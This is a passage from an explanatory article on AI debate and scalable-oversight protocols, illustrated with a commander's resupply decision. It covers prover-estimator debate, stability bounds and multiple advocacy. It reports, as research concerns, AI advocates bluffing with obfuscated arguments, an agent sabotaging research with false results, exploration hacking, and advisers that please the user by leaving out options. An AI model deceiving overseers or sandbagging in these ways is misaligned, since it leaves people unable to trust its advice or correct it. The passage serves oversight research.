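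The greatest limitation is the length of the written argument. If an AI system reaches its forecast in 1,000 steps, using patterns it has learned, and each step takes 1,000 simpler steps to explain to a person, the full argument has a million steps. In recursive debate, the system would write out only its own 1,000 steps, the opponent would pick one, and the system would expand that one into another 1,000. This would reduce the million steps to 2,000.

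But it also makes obfuscated arguments possible again. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the first advocate can fill its 1,000 steps with claims that neither side knows how to settle. If one is false, the opponent can't tell which and may have to expand them all.

The same article describes a possible test for bluffing. The opponent invents a similar question whose answer it already knows, for example by multiplying two primes and asking whether the product has a factor in a certain range, and asks a fresh copy of the first advocate. If the copy cannot answer, the first advocate probably does not know the answers it claims to know. But the test question has to be indistinguishable from the real ones, and for some problems, writing one is as hard as solving the original. A commander could try something similar by asking about a past truce whose outcome she knows, though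 the system might recognize the truce from its training data.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to recursion but no longer require the opponent to find the flaw. The "prover" defends an answer, and the "estimator" says how likely it thinks each claim is. Leaving out some details of the scoring, a debate works like this:

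1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover splits its claim into a few smaller claims that together settle it. This is called decomposition.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the smaller claims.
4. The prover picks one of them to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
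5. The advocates repeat steps 2 to 4 with that claim. The prover gains points if the estimator's new probabilities are inconsistent with its previous one in the direction the prover predicted. It loses points if they differ in the other direction.
6. When the claim is simple enough, a person judges it. The prover gains or loses points according to how far the estimator was from that judgement, and in which direction.

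The game is zero-sum. In earlier forms of recursive debate, the opponent chose which step to debate next and lost if that step was true. The estimator can instead report uncertainty about where the flaw is, and the prover has to show that this uncertainty is unreasonable.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten smaller ones, one of which is false, and neither side can identify the false one. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one, which is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides a possible flaw among ten more claims, the estimator will typically be off by about one point in the next round. The prover earns almost nothing because it cannot find the flaw either.

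Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the estimator to a code reviewer. A reviewer who can't find a bug can often still say which parts of the code are likely to have one and ask for tests of them. An author who has tested the code well can answer these doubts.

#### What the protocol guarantees

An honest prover can expect a positive reward against any estimator if it can answer all the smaller claims and its decomposition is stable. Stability has a precise meaning. A decomposition is stable with a value of ρ (the Greek letter rho) if the following holds for every probability ε:

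if each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong

A lower ρ means a more robust argument. Suppose a conclusion requires ten claims to be true. If each has a 10% chance of being false, it could be that exactly one is always false, though which one varies. The conclusion would then be certain to fail, so ρ is 10.

This definition comes from the paper's July 2026 revision, which uses the overall probability of each claim. The original version defined stability by how likely each claim was given the others, which caused an error in its main theorem.

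Without stability, a dishonest estimator could defeat a true argument by assigning a little doubt to each of its claims. It could rate the conclusion very unlikely while giving each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true, and the prover would gain little by showing that any one of them was certain.

If the prover is dishonest, the estimator does not need stability. For any given prover, there is an estimator that can hold down the rewards for wrong answers, even if the argument is obfuscated, and it needs only a limited amount of computation beyond the prover's own. This guarantee has several weaknesses:

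- It holds on average over many questions, so the estimator may still lose on a particular one. That is acceptable for training an AI system but less comforting to a commander with one decision to make.
- The estimator has to adapt to the prover it faces. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover.
- The limit on the estimator's computation grows at least eightfold with each additional claim in a split. For ten claims, that is a factor of more than a billion, so the prover has to split its argument into very few pieces at a time.
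- The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but its method of constructing one requires the true answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one.

The theorem also covers only questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that somebody could check, given enough time. "Is there a better plan than the daylight convoy?" is not such a question. A named plan and the evidence for it can prove that the answer is yes, but nothing comparable can prove that it is no, because the list of possible plans is open-ended. The protocol might therefore help the commander judge whether a truce will hold, but it cannot prove that her list is complete.

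### An objection to fragile arguments

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, who had all worked on the revised prover-estimator paper, published a simpler protocol that handles the same class of stable arguments. One advocate, Alice, defends an answer against another, Bob:

1. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in those claims. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately.
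3. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random. He is more likely to pick the claims on which the conclusion depends most.
4. The advocates repeat this with the claim he picked, until it is simple enough for a person to judge. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer, and Bob wins if not.

Bob only has to understand the structure of Alice's argument. He does not need to know which claim is false, or even estimate how likely each one is.

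#### Checking 99 papers

In Li and colleagues' example, a claim is true if a majority of 99 published papers (at least 50) are sound and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 do. If the overall claim is false, no more than 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17. If Bob checks one of her 66 papers at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about one in four) of finding one she is wrong about. Eleven independent checks would catch her at least 95% of the time.

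If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false one is enough to overturn the majority. If just one is false, a random check has only a 2% chance of finding it, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. In general, if she says that *s* papers support the claim and the claim is false, one random check finds a mistake with probability at least (*s* − 49) / *s*.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest she can be wrong about if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a mistake |
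|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 51% |

The sensitivity of an argument is one divided by this chance, so it is about 4 for 66 papers and 50 for 50 papers. Mathematicians call it fractional block sensitivity, and it is the ρ in prover-estimator debate. Because Bob can object, Alice has to use arguments with a margin for error.

Whether a single paper is sound may itself be too hard for a person to judge. Suppose that Alice has to defend her verdict on it with another 99 claims, and one of those with 99 more. If the sensitivity is at most 4 at every level, Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim each time. Over three levels, his chance of catching her is at least

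1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64

A single run might have only a 1/64 chance of catching her, but 191 independent runs would catch her with a probability of at least 1 − (63/64)¹⁹¹, or about 95%. Each run ends with one human judgement, so this would take 191 judgements, while checking the whole argument would mean judging 99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299 end claims.

Alice has more to do, because she must answer 99 claims at each of the three levels, or 297 in every run. This division of labour is sensible if her answers take little time and effort to produce and human judgements take a lot.

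The guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate. They apply to each individual question, and Bob can follow the same honest strategy whatever Alice does. If the original claim is true and Alice has a suitable decomposition that she can answer correctly, she never loses.

### True arguments that fail the test

Prover-estimator debate and Li and colleagues' protocol both reject some true arguments because a small change would overturn them. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, the claim is true, but the rules have to reject Alice's argument for it because checking a few papers cannot distinguish 50 supporting papers from 49.

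Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. Li and colleagues add that people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on many uncertain judgements all being right. Mathematical proofs are an exception, because one wrong step can ruin an otherwise good proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate only for the rest.

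Some of the best options on a commander's list may also depend on delicate arguments. Suppose a truce will work only if all five armed groups near the outpost keep to it, so the argument for it has a sensitivity of 5. If the limit is 4, the opponent can object and win without giving any reason to think that any group will break the truce. A plan that needs many people to cooperate will tend to fail this test more easily than one that can survive a few setbacks.

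The advocate for the truce may be able to change the plan to make it pass. If an escort stands by to deal with one hostile group, the truce needs only four of the five groups to cooperate. The plan would then fail only if at least two of the advocate's five claims were false, and in that case checking one claim at random would find a false one at least two times in five. The sensitivity falls to 2.5, and the opponent can no longer object. The change also improves the plan. An advocate needs only one sufficiently robust argument, even if it could also have made many fragile ones.

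Rejecting a fragile argument is safe only if the alternative is safe. A developer loses very little by rejecting a training answer, but a commander who rejects the truce still has to supply the outpost, and she may send a convoy that loses trucks and drivers. She should therefore apply the same test to the forecast for the convoy. If both forecasts fail, the protocol gives her no reason to prefer either plan.

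### The fewest judgements that could be enough

Better rules might seem likely to reduce the 191 judgements to a handful, but Li and colleagues prove that there is a limit. Suppose that every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, that there are *d* levels, and that each end claim asks a different question. Any method that learns about human judgement only by asking people questions, and is wrong with a probability of at most *e*, then needs at least

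(1 − 2*e*) × ρᵈ

judgements. For a sensitivity of 4, three levels and a 5% chance of error, this comes to 0.9 × 64, or 58 when rounded up. Their protocol therefore uses a little over three times the minimum in this example. No cleverer opponent could settle the same argument with 20 judgements and be as reliable.

The proof compares a situation in which the original claim is true with one in which it is false. The two situations differ only in a few end claims, chosen from those the method is least likely to check. Unless the method checks one of these, it gets the same answers in both situations and cannot tell them apart.

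Li and colleagues see two possible ways around the limit. One is to use the advocates' abilities and limitations in some new way, though the researchers' proof already gives the judge an honest Bob's full help. The other is to gather information about human judgement by some means other than asking questions. Classical results in computer science get much stronger guarantees by examining the program that produces the answers, but nobody has such a program for a commander's judgement.

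#### Checking without an opponent

An argument may not need an opponent if its conclusion would still hold when a small share of the answers it relies on are wrong. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows how one untrusted AI system can prove such a conclusion to a much weaker checker. The checker looks up only a few of the answers, though it must look up more if the conclusion can tolerate only a smaller share of errors.

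Chen and colleagues present this as a way to avoid two of debate's assumptions, that the two systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. They also cite a proof that no such method works for every argument. If the conclusion depends on every answer being right, the checker has to examine them all.

Their method needs the argument's structure to be fixed from the start, whereas Alice can decide how to split a claim when she reaches it. Li and colleagues' sampling is also more efficient in some cases. For example, a checker who picks from the 66 papers that Alice says support her claim has a 26% chance of finding a mistake, compared with 17% when picking from all 99.

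This weakens one argument for the commander to add a second AI system. If the case for a convoy would still hold despite a few mistakes, her own staff might be able to test it well enough with random checks. But random checks only test claims already made, so they won't reveal an option that nobody has mentioned, such as a truce.

#### If the human judgements are wrong

Li and colleagues' guarantees assume that the human judgements at the end are correct, which is a strong assumption when there are 191 of them. Suppose people independently misjudge 1% of simple claims. An honest Alice would then lose at least one of 191 runs about 85% of the time, so a single loss would no longer show that she had lied.

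The commander could count Alice's losses instead. But a dishonest Alice may lose as few as one run in 64, or 1.6%, and an honest one would lose 1% of runs through human error alone. The commander would need many more runs to tell the two apart.

Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. With three people per claim, each wrong 1% of the time, the chance that an honest Alice loses any of the 191 runs falls from 85% to about 6%, though this takes 573 judgements. The calculation assumes that their mistakes are independent. If all three officers wrongly believe that the armed groups never keep their word, they will misjudge the same claims, and the majority answer will be wrong.

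## Setting up opposing advocates for a commander's decision

A headquarters can use opposing advocates in two ways. Developers can train the planning system by debate beforehand, so that the commander gets one answer without seeing the debate. Or the headquarters can stage a debate for her whenever she has a decision to make. Training takes none of her time, but its guarantees cover the system's average behaviour over many answers. A staged debate addresses the particular decision she faces, but takes up some of the time she has to make it.

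### Training the adviser by debate

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for trusting a system in one particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The case for trusting this agent rests on four claims:

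1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, so neither debater could do much better with any other strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. This share stays below a set limit while the agent is in use, because the company keeps debating its answers and retraining it.
4. An agent that makes so few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

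The first claim could be wrong in a way that keeps a truce from being proposed. Training can settle into a local equilibrium, where small changes of strategy gain nothing but a large one would. Suppose both copies of a planning system always open by proposing convoys and get better at choosing routes. If neither copy ever tries a truce, the judge never rewards one. Progress then levels off, as it would if the system had learned to find the best plan.

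Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a rewarding strategy so that training will not reinforce it. They write that nobody yet knows how to reliably get evidence that a model is not passing up large rewards. They suggest freezing one debater, continuing to train the other, and seeing whether the frozen one starts to lose. If developers froze their planning system and its opponent began winning by proposing truces, they would know the system had missed that option. But if the opponent never proposed a truce either, the system would look sound despite the omission.

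The second claim is about correct answers, but a list of two convoys and an air drop can be one-sided even when every statement on it is correct. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debating a question such as "are there untrue claims in this paper?" might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading. Debating each step the agent takes while preparing the paper would help somewhat, but they expect to need other methods too. They also exclude questions that involve value judgements. The commander's scores weigh lives against delay and political damage, so her choice of plan falls outside their case, though the forecasts behind it may not.

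### Errors that retraining cannot undo

The third and fourth claims require what Buhl and colleagues call a low-stakes setting, where a few decisions can do only a little damage. The potential damage is roughly the most that one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions the system makes before its next retraining.

Suppose a planning system gives 100 pieces of advice between retrainings and 1% of them are wrong. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one error and only a 0.3% chance of five or more. The system is therefore fairly safe if it takes five errors to cause serious harm, but unsafe if it takes one. Errors that cluster are more dangerous, because a 1% average still allows five errors in as many as one in five batches of 100.

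Some military planning is low-stakes. A poor weekly truck schedule causes delays, and the staff can correct it the following week. But retraining the system cannot undo the loss of a convoy in an ambush. Buhl and colleagues say that the fourth claim fails by definition in high-stakes settings. The third fails because developers can no longer rely on training during use to keep the system's behaviour from changing.

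They suggest generating many candidate actions and debating them before the system acts on any of them. This might repair the third claim but would only partly repair the fourth. In a headquarters, the plans would be debated before the commander gives an order, which would again take up time before the decision. Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques can support a strong safety case of this kind. For now, debate training gives reason to expect better advice on average, but a commander facing an irreversible choice needs some further check.

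### George's multiple advocacy

Presidents faced the problem of one-sided staff advice long before AI. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed turning disagreements within the US government into a balanced debate. The president, or whoever manages the process on the president's behalf, has three tasks:

1. Make sure that the advocates between them cover the range of interesting options.
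2. Equalise the resources that advocates need, or compensate those who have fewer.
3. Find and correct faults in the process before they affect the decision.

George gave the management of this system to the president's national security adviser, whom he called the "custodian-manager". The custodian should not also recommend policies, defend them in public, carry them out or look after the president's personal power, because those jobs conflict with running a fair process. *The National Security Advisor and Staff* (Burke, 2024) describes a similar role, the "honest broker", which involves concern for both the balanced representation of views and the quality of the process.

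The method needs advocates with comparable resources, a leader who takes part and enough time. In his notes, George defines resources broadly to include access to the president, outside allies and responsibility for carrying out the policy, which gives an adviser's words more weight. A headquarters can give two AI systems equal computing power and equal time with the commander, but neither system will be responsible for carrying out the plan. If the officer who runs the convoys sides with one of them, their resources are no longer equal.

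The debate is supposed to take place in front of the commander. If she reads only a summary, the person or system that wrote it can leave out the truce again.

Multiple advocacy takes time, which is hardest to provide in a crisis. George observes that a crisis strains the method but also makes a balanced examination of the options more important than ever. He cites simulation experiments in which political decision makers under crisis conditions searched less for alternatives and considered fewer of them.

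### Why presidents still missed options

Asking advisers for every option does not guarantee a full list. According to one account George cites, President Johnson's advisers converged on bombing North Vietnam even though he had asked for all the options. Other sources suggest that Johnson had made clear he did not intend to lose South Vietnam, so his advisers may have thought they knew which options he would accept. An AI system trained to please its user could draw a similar conclusion from a commander's remarks about convoys.

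Advisers who do dissent may be punished for it. After Vice President Humphrey argued against the bombing in 1965, the White House reportedly excluded him from its inner councils for some months. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a review of three decades of research, concludes that devil's advocacy gives some protection against conformity but is very difficult to put into practice. An AI advocate has no career to protect, but the company that sells it may want to keep its contract.

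Even a lively debate can rest on poor information. George considered the Eisenhower administration's 1954 debate over intervening in Indochina an unusually vigorous case of multiple advocacy, but he found that none of the participants had an adequate analytical basis for what they said.

*The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian* (Moens, 1988) tested multiple advocacy against four foreign policy issues from President Carter's first two years, including the fall of the Shah of Iran. Carter's system was close to what George had recommended. Moens found the basic principles sound, but the method did not produce multiple options when the advisers largely agreed. A commander has the same problem when both AI systems analyze the decision in terms of vehicles and routes.

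Moens therefore disagreed with George about the custodian. He argued that when opinions are too close together, the custodian can improve the process by joining the debate to widen the range of options, provided this does not become a habit. A later case supports his view. *The Role of the National Security Advisor and the 2006 Iraq Strategy* (2014) finds that Stephen Hadley, President George W. Bush's adviser, acted as an honest broker in the 2006 strategy review while also contributing alternative ideas. It attributes his success in both roles mainly to his credibility as the president's agent. A chief of staff whom the commander trusts might similarly run a fair debate between two AI systems and then ask why neither mentioned an option such as a truce.

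### Destler's objections and George's reply

Destler (1972), in *Comment*, objected that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but paid little attention to how a custodian would get enough leverage to perform it. Destler thought George's example, Eisenhower's assistant Robert Cutler, had far less influence than the role would require.

Destler also pointed out that officials may not carry out a president's decision as intended, and that a president who chooses between conflicting advice also chooses between advisers. He quoted Theodore Sorensen, who had worked for President Kennedy, on why presidents are slow to overrule a cabinet officer whose pride or prestige is at stake.

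George's *Rejoinder to “Comment” by I. M. Destler* (1972) lists three more crises in which multiple advocacy seemed to have helped: the Formosa Straits in 1954–55, Quemoy in 1958 and Laos in 1961. George also complained that Destler had not addressed the drawbacks of President Nixon's highly centralised system, including its search for "pure" options uninfluenced by any advocate.

AI advocates weaken some of Destler's objections, because a commander can overrule a program without hurting its pride or making it resist her order out of resentment. The custodian still needs enough leverage to obtain data from units that do not want to share it and to delay a decision if the list of options looks thin.

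The additional crises George discusses are also limited evidence that multiple advocacy helps find a truce. He credited it with discouraging questionable choices, which differs from adding a good option that nobody had raised.

Centralised staff work has had at least one success of that second kind. George quotes a passage by Destler saying that, before Nixon renounced biological weapons, only the Army really wanted them. Yet the question had never reached the president, because neither the secretary of state nor the secretary of defense would accept the political consequences of recommending a change. Destler says a formal study requested by the White House played an important part in Nixon's decision. A commander might get the same benefit by ordering a study of every way to supply the outpost, including those that no branch of her staff wants to propose.

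### Why a few inspections can still take a long time

Theoretical work on debate offers some hope that a busy commander could judge a very large argument. In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced debate query complexity, which measures how much of a debate a judge has to look at. For a yes-or-no question *f* about an input of *n* bits, DQC(*f*) is the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, in the input and the debate together, so that the honest side can force the right verdict whatever the other side does.

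Their main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*)}

The theorem equates two classes of questions. The left side is PSPACE plus a moderately long hint that may depend on the input's length but not on its content. The right side is every question that a judge can settle by inspecting a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

One half of the proof starts from a debate with a fast judge who might read all of it. Alice then writes out that judge's calculation, as she would any other, and Bob disputes one step. If the calculation has *m* steps, the real judge reads log₂ *m* bits to find the disputed step and three more to check it.

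The other half counts the places a judge could look. Each bit she reads can send her to one of two places next, so a judge who reads *ℓ* bits can reach fewer than 2^*ℓ* places. If *ℓ* grows only logarithmically, there are few enough places that a table of moderate size can describe everything she might do, and that table serves as the hint.

A judge cannot do much better than this. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, she needs to inspect at least log₂ *n* bits in total, counting both the input and the debate. For an input of a million bits, that is about 20 bits. If she inspected bits at random and tolerated some error, she would save at most about three bits.

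But the definition doesn't limit the length of the debate. For a calculation of a trillion steps, the judge inspects 43 bits while Alice writes out a trillion values. If the number of steps doubles, the judge reads one more bit and Alice writes twice as much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the advocates can skip rounds the judge would never inspect, but when the judge inspects 43 bits, this guarantees only that the debate needs at most about nine trillion rounds.

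The theorem also assumes advocates with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't account for how long they take to write and check the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds under realistic limits and whether debates between actual language models behave this way.

A single inspection can also be slow. Suppose the planning system takes ten minutes to write its case against a truce, the opponent takes ten minutes to find the weakest step, and the commander reads that step in one minute. If the step concerns whether the new leader of an armed group has agreed to a truce, someone has to ask him, and a messenger might need six hours. The commander cannot decide until the answer arrives, even though it settles only one line of a long argument.

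### The resupply decision under four arrangements

The commander's chance of hearing about the truce depends on how she sets up her advisers. In the table, each system has a 30% chance of thinking of a truce from the data in the planning database. In the last arrangement, the second system can also read the liaison officers' reports, which raises its chance to 50%. Both percentages are invented. The correlations between the systems' oversights are the ones given earlier for true-or-false claims, 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

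Assuming the commander always chooses the best option she has heard of, she gets 80 points if somebody names the truce and 60 if nobody does.

| Arrangement | Where the truce can appear | Chance that it does | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | On its list, or in reply to a question | 30% | 66.0 |
| Two advocates assigned to listed options | Only on the original list | 30% | 66.0 |
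| Two advocates free to open with any option | In either opening | 43% | 68.7 |
| Two free advocates from different developers, with separate access to the data | In either opening | 59% | 71.8 |

A single AI adviser may omit the truce because it failed to generate that option or because it had a reason to leave it out. The commander can ask what else might work, but if the system has no information about the armed groups, it will suggest more convoy plans.

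Assigned advocates add no options to the list. One defends the daylight convoy and the other the air drop, and either would weaken its own case by praising a truce. However, the table understates the advocates' value because it assumes the commander never misjudges a listed plan. If she would otherwise have chosen the night convoy, a good debate could gain her 10 points.

Free advocates can name the truce, but both may overlook it, or keep quiet about it if they expect the commander to underrate it. Under the original rules of debate, an advocate that thinks of the truce after the openings would lose for changing its answer. A headquarters can drop that rule for staged debates and let either side add an option at any point.

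Most of the improvement in the last row comes from the liaison reports. If the second system came from a different developer but read only the planning database, the chance would be 46%. Separate access should therefore mean that each system has its own route to all the data. Dividing the data could leave one system with the report about market traders and the other with the record of last spring's truce, and neither might connect the two. Even with full access, both systems will miss a hint that a liaison officer heard yesterday and never wrote down.

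In any of these arrangements, the custodian could also ask each system for a plan of a kind not yet on the list, with no penalty if the commander rejects it, and could ask the liaison officer for one too. George recounts that N. R. F. Maier, who studied problem-solving groups, advised leaders to require a second solution after the group finds its first, because this brings up issues the group had overlooked or suppressed.

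Delay can cancel these gains. Suppose the commander loses 4 points for each hour of waiting because the outpost is running low on ammunition. Two free advocates add 2.7 points on average compared with one adviser, so their debate is worth holding only if it takes less than about 40 minutes. The last arrangement adds 5.8 points, so it can take just under an hour and a half before the delay cancels the gain. If a messenger then needs six hours to confirm the truce, the commander loses 24 points, more than the 20 the truce would gain over the daylight convoy.

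A commander can greatly reduce this problem by holding the debate early. Roger Hilsman, whose work George cites, distinguished policy made in a crisis from policy made in anticipation of one. A month before the outpost's stocks run low, the staff could argue about how to supply it, while there is still time to send someone to talk to the armed groups. On the day of the decision, the commander would then need to check only what had changed, such as whether one of the groups has a new leader.
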